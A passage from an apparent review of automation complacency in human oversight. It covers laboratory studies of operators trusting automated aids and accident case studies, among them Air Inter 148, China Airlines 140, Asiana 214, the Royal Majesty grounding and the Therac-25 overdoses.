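Bahner and colleagues concluded that operators can trust each of a machine's functions separately. This is sensible when the machine's alarm is unreliable but its diagnoses are sound. It also means that instructors have to know in advance how the machine is likely to fail, and show trainees each kind of failure. Bainbridge's point that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault applies here.

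The students who followed the wrong diagnosis had watched for missed alarms no less carefully than the others, and had overlooked no more of them. The group was small enough that a moderate link between the two kinds of error could have gone unnoticed, but the result does not support the idea that an employer could solve the problem by screening out a few complacent people.

A single failure during training helped a good deal when the later failure was of the same kind. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 9 of 44 students followed the first wrong diagnosis they met, compared with 2 of 44 students who had already met one at the start of the session. Those two had seen 20 correct diagnoses in between, and none of the 22 students who had seen only five made the mistake. The effect of training might therefore fade, although two people are far too few to show it. Nobody in these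 experiments had to remember the lesson for more than a few hours. If the effect does fade, operators would need to meet further failures during ordinary work, which is the reasoning behind proposals that AI companies should plant flaws in their models' output.

### Showing the machine's confidence and its evidence

Designers can also help people decide better when to check automation. In 2006, John McGuirl and Sarter tested this with 30 pilots and an aid for handling ice on the aircraft. All of the pilots knew the aid's overall reliability, and some also saw a display of its confidence from moment to moment. The pilots with this display had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response was not working.

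Such a display can help only if the confidence it shows is a good guide to whether the machine is right. If it showed high confidence when the machine was wrong, people would have a reason to check less when checking matters most.

An alternative is to show operators the information the machine uses. Wickens describes experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. An aid advised them how to turn or climb aircraft to avoid each other. After several blocks of perfect advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would bring an aircraft into conflict with a third one. Half of the participants had a display that showed the aircraft's altitudes from the side, unlike the usual radar picture.

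People without the side view did much worse when the automation first failed than when it was working normally. The side view prevented much of this drop in performance, and also helped a little when the advice was right. People who had it were better at answering questions about where the aircraft were, which suggests that it worked by keeping them better informed. Wickens calls this close to a "free lunch" because people kept the benefits of the automation. The side view made checking quick, so the result also fits the idea that people skip checks to save effort. Designers would probably find it harder to make checking quick for a decision that depends on fifty pages of documents.

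### Taking turns with the machine

Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy tested a periodic return to manual work in 1996, using the three-task simulation. For the first 40 minutes, all groups were poor at detecting failures of the automated engine monitoring. Some participants then did the engine monitoring themselves for ten minutes before handing it back to the automation. For the rest of the session, they detected more automation failures than participants whose engine monitoring had stayed automated.

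Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tested two ways of deciding when to switch a task between automatic and manual control in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. In their first experiment, a computer measured the electrical activity of participants' brains and switched a tracking task between the two modes according to how engaged they seemed. This had no significant effect on performance, although people with a more complacent attitude to automation were better aware of what was going on. In the second, participants could press a button to automate the tracking for ten seconds. They managed the simulated resources worse and reported a higher workload than people without the button.

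The experiments tested only whether it helped to time the switches between manual and automatic control by a person's brain activity or choice. Each participant in the comparison groups received the same sequence of switches as someone in the main group, but had no influence over it. Since everyone took turns with the machine, neither result is evidence against returning to manual work. Basing the timing on brain activity or choice apparently did not help much, and choosing was itself an extra task. A fixed timetable, like Bainbridge's short period of hands-on control in each shift, would be simpler.

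### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Another remedy is to make people think before they see or accept the advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) compared several designs of this kind with ordinary AI advice that came with an explanation. Their 199 participants had to choose changes to a meal. In one design they made their own choice first, in another they had to wait for the advice, and in a third they saw it only if they asked. People followed the AI's wrong advice less often with these designs, but they also liked them less. The designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking the most.

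Making a diagnosis before seeing the machine's should protect operators against looking at the readings without taking them in, because they need that information to reach their own conclusion. It would also leave a record of what they thought before the machine influenced them.

But people who have committed themselves to an answer may defend it. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help, and had some of them record a provisional answer first. Those radiologists agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer did not slow them down, contrary to the usual objection to such a step. Because it also led them to use less good advice, whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the machine is right when the person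 is wrong.

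## Accident reports from cockpits and a ship's bridge

In laboratory studies, the automation usually failed because an experimenter made it fail. In several well-known accidents, the automation followed its settings, but the crew were wrong about what those settings were or what effect they would have. Investigators reconstruct such accidents from flight recorders, wreckage and interviews.

### What a mode is

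An autopilot's mode determines which quantity the autopilot controls. In one mode it holds an altitude, in another it descends at a fixed number of feet per minute, and in a third it descends at a fixed angle. Cockpits have little room, so one knob often serves several modes. Turning it to the same number can produce a gentle descent or a dangerous one, depending on the mode.

Pilots change modes by pressing buttons, but modes also change without a command. When a climbing aircraft nears its selected altitude, the autopilot switches from climbing to levelling off. A pilot who pulls back the thrust levers may also unintentionally switch the automatic throttle into another mode. Often the only sign of the change is a short label on a screen.

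Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied these problems through the 1990s, used the term "mode awareness" for a pilot's grasp of the current mode and what it will do next. Without it, pilots experience "automation surprises", in which the aircraft does something they did not expect. In a 1989 survey by Earl Wiener, about 55 per cent of Boeing 757 pilots said the automation still surprised them after more than a year of flying the aircraft. Sarter and Woods found much the same among pilots of a different aircraft at another airline.

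Surveys depend on what pilots remember, and many surprises are harmless, so Sarter and Woods also watched 20 experienced airline pilots use the automation of a Boeing 737 in a simulator. The pilots managed routine tasks well. They had trouble when the situation was unusual and time was short, mostly because they had lost track of the mode or did not fully understand how the modes worked together. A later simulator study with pilots of the more automated Airbus A320 found that surprises still occurred, and that pilots had more chances to intervene too late or not at all.

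In 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots looked at speed, altitude and other basic instruments much more than at the mode labels. They often failed to confirm a mode they had selected themselves or to notice one that had changed automatically. Sarter and Woods attributed such lapses to a breakdown in coordination between people and machines rather than to a fault in the pilots.

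### Air Inter 148: an angle or a speed

An Air Inter A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg on the evening of 20 January 1992, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. A320 pilots used the same knob to set either the angle or the rate of descent. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111*, the window beside the knob showed "-3.3" for an angle of 3.3 degrees and "-33" for a rate of 3,300 feet a minute.

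The captain had worked out that the approach needed a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet a minute, and had said the angle aloud, but the aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) considered it "quite probable" that he believed he was setting an angle, though it did not treat the matching numbers as proof. He might have forgotten to change the mode, or pressed an identical button, near the knob, that switched the altitude display between feet and metres.

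The investigators thought it equally plausible that the pilot meant to use vertical speed and dialled "33" because that number was in his head, which would be a slip of memory rather than mode confusion. They considered a faulty control panel very improbable but could not rule it out.

Whatever the cause, the crew apparently believed they were on a normal descent, and they had 58 seconds before impact to notice the error. About 20 seconds in, the vertical speed indicator had reached the end of its scale and turned amber, and the nose was unusually low. With 28 seconds left, the captain noticed that the aircraft was going too fast and extended the airbrakes, but he did not ask why it was speeding up. Ten seconds later, the crew should have compared their height with the minimum for that distance from the beacon. They were about 550 feet below it, and neither pilot made the check aloud. The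 captain then said they would have to watch the descent, but the co-pilot was talking about their sideways position. An automatic voice announced "two hundred" feet one second before impact.

Both pilots were concentrating on the aircraft's sideways position because the controller's radar guidance had not lined them up with the approach. They were also extending the flaps and lowering the wheels. Still, the investigators thought the captain more likely failed to question the speed because of "almost total confidence" in the autopilot than because of overload.

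This confidence did not extend to the whole aircraft. The captain had put off moving to the A320 for as long as he could. Seven weeks before the accident, he had overridden the autopilot when another A320 began descending at 5,000 feet a minute, and nobody ever explained why. He was still discussing the incident on the day he died. Yet he was not watching the descent, which suggests that experiencing one failure does not make people check everything more closely. The investigators suggested that he was wary of the aircraft in general but trusted the basic autopilot modes, which resembled ones he had used before. The Berlin students likewise became warier only of the function that had failed.

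Airbus taught pilots to confirm every selection on the main flight display, but that display did not show the chosen rate or angle of descent. Even so, the Commission of Investigation could not show that the layout had caused the error or stopped the crew from noticing it. Training and experience also mattered. The captain had flown the A320 for 162 hours and the co-pilot for 61, and they may never have seen the amber warning before.

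The investigators listed the reasons the crew missed the descent "in no particular order of importance", so they did not say whether trust or the display mattered more. They gave great weight to the lack of mutual checking between two pilots who barely spoke. They also mentioned the lack of a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when the ground is dangerously close. They did not list fatigue. Airbus later changed the display to show "-3300" in vertical-speed mode, according to the FAA.

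### China Airlines 140: the right label, the wrong remedy

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines A300 was flying an approach to Nagoya, Japan, by hand when he accidentally triggered the go lever, which commands a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. The engines gained power, and the guidance system changed to go-around mode. The captain read the mode correctly, but the aircraft crashed 100 seconds after the first officer triggered the lever, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

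The captain noticed within five seconds and told the first officer to disengage the mode. Then one of them switched on both autopilots, probably hoping to return to the landing path. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the autopilots were still in go-around mode and applied nose-up control while the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to lower the nose. His wheel moved the elevators, hinged surfaces on the tail, but the autopilots moved the whole horizontal stabiliser to which the elevators are attached, an area about three times as large. The stabiliser reached almost its full nose-up position in only about 18 seconds.

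For a time the two movements cancelled out and the aircraft kept descending towards the runway. The crew seem to have believed that they could correct the path by pushing harder on the wheel. Pushing on the wheel could help the autopilot in other phases of an approach, but it had a different effect in go-around mode. The crew also seem to have thought that selecting landing mode would cancel the go-around, but they first had to choose other modes for both direction and height.

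The pilots had several signs that something was wrong. The screen still showed go-around mode, which the captain mentioned twice more, and the control wheel was unusually heavy. The first officer switched off the autopilots after 31 seconds, but this left the stabiliser where it was, and he said he still could not push the nose down. Then a system meant to prevent stalling added power, which pitched the nose up further. The captain took the controls, tried to continue the landing, and finally chose to go around. The nose rose to more than 40 degrees above the horizon, and the aircraft stalled. In the 87 seconds from when the autopilots were engaged to the crash, neither pilot seems to have realised where the stabiliser was.

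The crew were struggling against the automation, so excessive trust is not a good explanation for their actions. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission named 12 factors, acting as a chain or in combination, and did not rank them. They include the captain's delay in taking over, poor coordination, and the crew's inadequate understanding of the automation, which the investigators linked to an unclear manual. Fatigue is not among the 12. In their analysis, the investigators also found that the training was not necessarily sufficient for such a complicated system. The warning was also inadequate, as Airbus had originally provided a sound for stabiliser movement but had removed it for periods when the autopilot was in command.

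Airbus also had earlier evidence of the danger from similar incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991, and had offered airlines a modification to the flight control computers. It recommended the change but did not make it mandatory, and China Airlines had decided to make it when the computers next needed repair.

### Asiana 214: a throttle that no longer controlled speed

On 6 July 2013, an Asiana Boeing 777 hit the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The captain at the controls was training on the 777 beside an instructor, and a third pilot was observing.

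The aircraft was too high, so the captain chose an autopilot mode that he expected would bring it down faster. Because the aircraft was below the altitude selected on the panel, the autopilot began to climb instead. The captain disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, this put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots noticed the change. The airline argued that the crew reasonably believed the throttle would keep the aircraft fast enough to land, according to GBH's *NTSB* (2014).

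Some Asiana pilots had a habit, not mentioned in the manuals, that might have saved this crew. They switched off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, and then turned one back on. With the autopilot off, this would have made the throttle control speed again. A presentation by the NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, shows that the crew switched their flight directors separately, so both were never off at the same time.

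The clearest cue was the airspeed, which kept falling while the levers stayed at idle. At 500 feet the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute and did not meet the airline's conditions for continuing, but nobody made the required call. The instructor called "speed" at 90 feet, when the aircraft was flying at 110 knots instead of the intended 137. By then the throttle had been in HOLD for more than a minute.

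The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Asiana crash as the crew's mismanagement of the descent, unintended loss of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and late go-around. Contributing factors included complicated automation that Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had not described adequately. Plane & Pilot's *Asiana Flight 214* also lists weak supervision by the instructor and fatigue. The board's full report attributed the poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. The evidence probably can't separate these factors, since nobody knows how often three rested pilots would have checked the airspeed.

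### The *Royal Majesty*: more than 33 hours off course

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot steered by positions from a GPS receiver. The NTSB found that the receiver's antenna cable came loose about 52 minutes into the voyage. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's heading and speed. Wind and sea slowly pushed the ship sideways, and neither the receiver nor the autopilot allowed for this.

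One safeguard could have caught the error. According to the NTSB, the autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But the receiver was now using dead reckoning too, so the two positions matched while the ship drifted away from both. The receiver labelled its data as invalid, but nobody had programmed the autopilot to recognise the label.

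The officers thought they were following a satellite track. The only direct signs that the receiver had switched to dead reckoning were a brief alarm and a small "DR" on its display, according to BoatTEST's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty*. The officers plotted the ship's position regularly, but they took it from the same receiver, so their plots repeated its error. They could have found the error at any time by checking Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system.

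On the second evening, a lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead", a sign of shallows. According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*, the second officer acknowledged the report and did nothing. At about 22:25 the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. It had left Bermuda at about midday the day before, according to Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003), so the change had gone unnoticed for more than 33 hours. Nobody was hurt, but the NTSB put the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

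Of the four accidents, this is the clearest case of complacency. The crew had over a day to catch the error, faced no emergency and had an independent instrument within reach. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge first, then the company's failure to train them, defects in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. The board also criticised international standards for training and for the design and testing of such bridges. BoatTEST adds fatigue as a cause, but the board's statement does not mention it, and BoatTEST wrongly says the ship was lost.

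### How mode confusion and complacency feed each other

Mode confusion is a false belief, whereas complacency is a lack of checking, and either can happen without the other. The captain at Nagoya kept noticing the go-around label, so he was not neglecting it. A pilot who knows that altitude hold is on can still leave the altimeter unchecked for six minutes.

A false belief about the mode makes infrequent checking seem reasonable. If the automatic throttle is controlling the speed, a busy pilot can check the airspeed less often, as Moray and Inagaki would advise. If the throttle is in HOLD, the pilot needs to check every few seconds. The Asiana crew were wrong about the mode, so they were likely to misjudge how often to check, and checking too seldom delayed their discovery of the mistake. The officers on the *Royal Majesty* were in the same position for a day and a half.

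Training in how the modes work should reduce confusion, but it may not make anyone check more often. A reminder to check the automation may not help much if people respond by rereading a label they misunderstand. It is safer to check the result, such as the airspeed, the height or the ship's position, using an instrument that does not depend on the automation. This can expose an error even if the operator does not know which mode is on. The operator must still take in the reading, which some of the Berlin students failed to do.

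### Errors that never became accidents

Accident files leave out the crews who made the same mistake and landed safely, so the Air Inter investigators looked at training and reported incidents to see how often crews catch a wrong mode. They learned that crews in training confused the two descent modes fairly often and generally corrected the error quickly. From reported incidents, they estimated that the confusion went undetected for some time about once in 100,000 flying hours. A320s had flown 1.4 million hours by the end of 1992, which would imply about 14 such errors. If the Strasbourg crash resulted from one of them, most of the other crews presumably noticed the error in time to avoid crashing.

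This is a rough estimate, and the true number of errors was probably higher. The Commission of Investigation warned that reporting systems tend to underestimate how often problems occur. It found at least two earlier incidents, in different countries, that closely resembled one of its explanations for the crash. Neither the manufacturer nor the certification authorities had known about them. French rules did not guarantee that pilots who volunteered reports would go unpunished, which gave them good reason not to report harmless mistakes.

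Hindsight can also distort how people judge a crew. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated that ending as more likely than people who hadn't been told it did, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Someone who knows that the aircraft hit a mountain near Strasbourg will see the amber indicator as an obvious warning, but to the crew it was one small change among many during 40 busy seconds. The investigators acknowledged that their understanding might differ substantially from what people knew at the time, and warned against using their report for anything except preventing accidents.

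Some of the investigators' findings depend less on hindsight than others. The airline's rules already required the height check, so the crew's failure to make it can be identified without knowing about the crash. The same is true of the missing call at 500 feet in San Francisco. "Almost total confidence" in the autopilot is much harder to establish. The investigators inferred it from what the pilots did not say or do, which comes close to the circular reasoning that Dekker criticised. The recorders did not show where either pilot was looking, or even which display the co-pilot had selected, and the investigators suggested studying the use of cockpit video.

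They judged only one source of information good enough for analysing errors of this kind, an airline's scheme that automatically searched its flight recordings for significant irregularities. The airline followed these up, asking the crew for information if necessary, but did not share the results with anyone else because it feared upsetting the delicate agreement on which the scheme depended.

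## The Therac-25 radiation overdoses

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave massive overdoses to at least six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Its operators often had no instrument that showed something was wrong, whereas the crew in each of the four accidents just described had at least one.

The fullest account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). There was no public inquiry of the kind that follows an air crash, so they reconstructed the events from lawsuits, letters and the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Rose (1994) adds in *FATAL DOSE* that Leveson was an expert witness in two of the lawsuits. The manufacturer told Rose that the account was inaccurate in places, but would not say where.

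### Two beams and a turntable

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, made the Therac-25, and hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. The machine accelerated electrons into a beam that could treat tumours near the skin directly. To treat deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays, which passed through a cone-shaped filter that made the beam even. The filter absorbed so much of the X-ray beam that X-ray mode required an electron current about 100 times stronger than electron mode did.

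A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. One position held magnets that spread the electrons over a safe area, another held the X-ray target and filter, and a third held a mirror for lining up the patient with ordinary light while the beam was off. The great danger was a beam of X-ray strength with the turntable outside the X-ray position, because nothing would then weaken the beam enough before it reached the patient.

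AECL's earlier models, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, were adapted from machines that already worked without a computer. They kept the original interlocks, devices that physically prevent the beam from coming on when something is out of place. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and chose not to duplicate all the hardware interlocks. One programmer wrote the software over several years, reusing some code from the older machines.

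### Six overdoses

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The doses in the accidents are estimates, and clinics that later simulated the faults got widely varying results.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose in rads | Explanation at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | The disease, or a normal reaction |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | A faulty switch on the turntable |
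| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | "Cause unknown" |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | An electric shock |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | A software fault |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | A second software fault |

Both Tyler patients died of their overdoses. The man treated at Yakima in 1987 already had terminal cancer, but died from complications related to the overdose. The woman in Marietta lost a breast and the use of her arm. The Hamilton patient died of her cancer, but would have needed a hip replacement had she lived. The first Yakima patient recovered after surgery, with a minor disability.

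### The first Tyler accident

The machine at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients in two years. On 21 March 1986, a man came for his ninth session, a 180-rad dose of electrons to his upper back. The operator positioned him, left the shielded room and typed the prescription at the console. Most patients received X-ray treatment, so out of habit she entered "x" for the mode instead of "e". She noticed, moved the cursor up and corrected the letter, then pressed the return key several times to keep the other values, a shortcut AECL had added because operators complained that entering the data took too long. The screen listed the settings as verified and the beam as ready, and she switched it on.

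After a moment the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on its side described this only as a "dose input 2" error, and the clinic's manuals did not explain it. An AECL technician later testified that the message meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The dose display showed 6 units delivered out of 202, which suggested that the dose was too low.

The stop was also a "pause", the less serious of two kinds of shutdown. After a "suspend" the operator had to reset the whole machine, but after a pause she could continue by pressing P, for "proceed". She did so, as usual, and the machine stopped again with the same message.

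The first burst had felt to the patient like an electric shock, or like hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the second one came. The operator could not see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, and she did not know anything was wrong until he pounded on the door. A doctor found reddened skin and suspected an electric shock. The clinic treated other patients with the machine for the rest of the day. Over the following weeks the man lost the use of his left arm and both legs, and he died five months after the accident.

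### How a quick correction defeated the software

The software ran several tasks at once, and any of them could read a shared value at the wrong moment. When the operator reached the bottom of the screen, one task treated the prescription as complete and began setting the magnets that steer the beam, which took about eight seconds. The task was supposed to check for corrections throughout, but a programming error made it stop checking after the first part of the wait.

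The operator went back, changed the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen within those eight seconds, so the beam settings stayed as they were for X-rays. A separate task picked up the change and moved the turntable to the electron position. The software never compared the beam settings with the turntable position. The screen showed the prescription she had typed, which was correct, but the machine was not set up to deliver it.

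The dose display was wrong for a different reason. The radiation exceeded what the beam detectors could measure, so they gave a low reading and a huge overdose looked like an underdose.

Only someone who typed quickly could trigger this fault. A beginner would probably have taken more than eight seconds, and the software would then have handled the correction properly. The operator's skill at the keyboard therefore helped to produce the error at Tyler, whereas experience at worst failed to protect people from the machine's errors in the experiments with pilots and doctors.

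### The counter that returned to zero

The second fault was discovered after the Yakima accident of 17 January 1987. The operator had gone into the treatment room to check the patient's position and moved the turntable to the mirror. He then gave the "set" command, which should have moved it back for an X-ray treatment.

During set-up, the software ran the same routine several hundred times and added one to a counter on each pass. If the counter was not zero, another routine checked the turntable. The counter could not go higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. According to Leveson and Turner, the operator gave the command at exactly that moment. The beam came on at full energy with the mirror still in its path.

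The console showed no dose, and the machine paused after five or six seconds. The operator pressed P to proceed, and the machine paused again. He then heard the patient's voice over the intercom and went into the treatment room. AECL corrected this fault by setting the counter to a fixed nonzero value on every pass.

Rose attributes the Hamilton overdose and the first one at Yakima to the same fault. Leveson and Turner are more cautious. They think software probably caused the Hamilton accident, but say nobody can determine which errors caused the first three accidents.

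### What the operators had learned

Therac-25 operators saw a great many error messages, often just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. The operator's manual did not explain the numbers. One operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to them, much as doctors can with frequent computer alerts. Most had nothing to do with patient safety, and a technician or the hospital physicist would get the machine running again. A therapist at another clinic reported that on some days there were about 40 malfunctions involving the dose rate alone. (Rose gives a much lower figure for the Marietta clinic, up to four messages a day.)

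Pressing P to resume a paused treatment was standard procedure. The operator at Hamilton tried five times to deliver one treatment because the display showed each time that the patient had received no dose. A technician then checked the machine and found nothing wrong, which was also not unusual.

The operator who testified had also learned in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible. Operators had often seen the machine pause without harm. But they could not tell from the messages that a pause might accompany a fatal dose, and their training suggested that none would.

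### What the hospitals heard from the manufacturer

When the patient in Marietta told the technician "You burned me", the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the electron beam could come on without the magnets spreading it. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not. The patient's doctors kept sending her for treatment on the same machine.

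After the Hamilton accident, AECL modified the turntable switches and told hospitals that the machine was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. The Yakima clinic's machine had these changes when a patient there developed a striped burn on her hip. AECL sent the clinic two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused it, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries elsewhere. The clinic's physicist later wrote that the staff did not believe the accelerator could have malfunctioned after such an improvement in safety. They X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes, and found no match.

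The Tyler staff received similar assurances after their first accident. An AECL engineer reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient, and the hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, recalled being told that AECL knew of no other overdoses. AECL's engineers suggested an electrical problem, but an independent firm tested for one and found none. Hager checked the calibration, and the clinic returned the machine to service on 7 April, four days before the second overdose.

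These hospitals checked heating pads and electrical faults as possible causes of the injuries because the information AECL gave them was good reason to rule out an overdose. Each clinic also knew only about its own patients. US rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries, so AECL was better placed than any clinic to notice a pattern.

### AECL's own confidence

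AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, and the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying either number. After the Hamilton accident, AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the failure. It told the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause, yet still claimed a 100,000-fold improvement in safety.

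In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose faults suspend treatment, so that operators could no longer press P to continue. It also asked for an independent device to check the turntable. AECL reduced the number of times an operator could press P from five to three, and did not add the device. Both Tyler accidents happened within the next six months.

In *Medical Devices*, an appendix to a 1995 book, Leveson traces AECL's complacency to confusing reliability with safety. The software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, which is a good record for most purposes. But by the rule used earlier, 30,000 treatments without an overdose show with 95 per cent confidence only that the overdose rate is below about 1 in 10,000. If each of the eleven machines treated 30 patients a day, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean an overdose about every six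 working weeks.

The company may have had reasons other than overconfidence for denying that its machine was at fault. The Marietta patient sued it in the autumn of 1985. Still told Rose that after he spoke to colleagues about her injury, someone from AECL called to warn him that such talk was libel unless he had proof. AECL said it had reacted quickly to the accidents. The documents do not show how much its staff believed their own assurances.

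### How the Tyler staff found the fault

On 11 April, the second Tyler patient was having electron treatment for skin cancer on his face. The same operator made the same quick correction, and "Malfunction 54" appeared again. This time the intercom was working, and she heard a loud noise and the patient moaning. She ran into the room, and he told her he felt "fire" on the side of his face.

Hager took the machine out of service immediately. The operator remembered exactly what she had done, and the two of them retyped the prescription at the console for hours until they got the message to appear. They worked out that it depended on how fast they made the correction. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough. An AECL engineer tried the next day and could not reproduce the message until Hager explained that he had to type faster.

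The operator who had pressed P out of habit in March helped to find the fault in April. Her change of behaviour fits the first-failure effect, but a simpler explanation is that the intercom was working in April, so she could hear that her patient was hurt. In March she had only a misleading display to go on.

Other hospital staff were sceptical too. In Marietta, Still stayed late trying to recreate the overdose but could not. A clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant. Before treating any patients, a Toronto hospital fitted its machine with a monitor that would shut off the beam if the dose was excessive.

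### How far operator complacency explains the overdoses

*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that people disregarded troubling signs because the operators had come to trust the machine over their own expertise. This fits the technician in Marietta, who had a patient in the room reporting a burn. It fits the operator in Tyler less well, because nothing in her expertise contradicted the display, which showed an underdose.

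Pressing P made some of the injuries worse, but even an operator who never pressed it would have overdosed all of these patients. The second Tyler patient died after a single burst, although the operator did not press P. At Yakima in 1987, each of the two bursts delivered an estimated 4,000 to 5,000 rads, so stopping after the first would have halved the overdose but still left the patient with about 50 times the prescribed amount. At Hamilton, if the five attempts delivered equal doses, stopping after the first would have spared the patient four-fifths of the radiation, but she would still have received more than ten times a typical treatment.

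The working definition of complacency also requires someone to have checked less than they reasonably should have. The clearest lapse at Tyler was treating a patient whom nobody could see or hear. One can criticise that without hindsight, and a working camera or intercom might well have prevented the second burst, though it could not have prevented the first.

In *The Therac-25*, which looks back after 30 years, Leveson (2017) objects to the habit of blaming operators for accidents that stem from the machine's design. She argues that it is unrealistic to expect operators to catch errors, particularly when the designers have given them no way to detect those errors. She writes of "dangerous complacency" but attributes it to the risk assessment. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) blame overconfidence in the design and poor risk assessment by both operators and regulators,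 which led people to discount the incidents.

Leveson's explanation better accounts for the overdoses themselves, because the operators could not have known that the beam was dangerous before they switched it on. But design does not fully explain why the accidents continued for 19 months. Patients were reporting burns, and people with more time and information than the operators decided that the machine could not be responsible. If "complacency" applies to this case at all, it best describes AECL's investigations, since AECL had the software, the accident reports and the engineers to test one against the other.

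### The same fault in an older machine

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, wondered whether the older Therac-20 had the same fault. His centre used a Therac-20 for teaching. The machine blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers whenever a new class of students arrived, sometimes three times a week, and then gave no trouble for months. Borger found that the students were making unusual corrections at the console, some of which triggered the same software error as at Tyler. When the error occurred on the Therac-20, independent circuits that monitored the beam kept it from turning on, so the error blew a fuse but harmed nobody.

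People in Chicago had paid no more attention to the warning signs than people elsewhere. Fuses had been blowing ever since the centre acquired the machine, but nobody connected this with the software until Borger heard about the accidents in Tyler. The interlocks kept patients safe whether or not anyone understood the fault.

The Therac-20's hardware interlocks also helped to hide the software fault. As long as they worked, the software seemed to have a clean safety record, and AECL reused some of its routines in the Therac-25, which lacked the same protection. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the reuse. Bainbridge described a similar problem with automatic controllers, which can correct for a fault so well that nobody notices it.

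AECL's first remedy after the Tyler accidents was a letter telling hospitals to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and tape over the contacts. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the danger or explain why the key had to be disabled. After the second Yakima accident, the FDA had AECL recommend that hospitals stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment, and an FDA official wrote that he was not convinced the software was free of other dangerous errors. The hospital physicists met AECL in Toronto that March and insisted on hardware protection regardless of any software changes.

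The final plan, of July 1987, included a circuit, independent of the software, that would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. It also added turntable interlocks, replaced the cryptic messages and made every dose fault suspend treatment. *Software engineers develop better clinical applications than physicists with coding skills* (Moseley, Park and Wang, 2026) states that later accelerators from all manufacturers kept beam monitoring separate from functions such as the user interface.

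David Judd, the physicist at Yakima, told Rose that he and an AECL representative tested the modified machine by aiming the beam at a block of plastic and trying to cause an accident. They disconnected the safety devices one by one, reactivated the "cursor up" key and finally reloaded the old software, but the circuit that measured each pulse still shut the machine down. Such a circuit protects only against dangers it can measure, and it would not have stopped a beam of normal strength aimed at the wrong part of the body.

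## Accident reports from industrial control rooms

The Therac-25 operator in Tyler could neither see nor hear her patient and had to rely on a display. Operators in industrial control rooms likewise know the plant almost entirely through instruments, whereas a pilot can also look out of the window or feel the nose drop. A refinery or power station may have hundreds of control loops, each of which automatically keeps something such as temperature near a set value.

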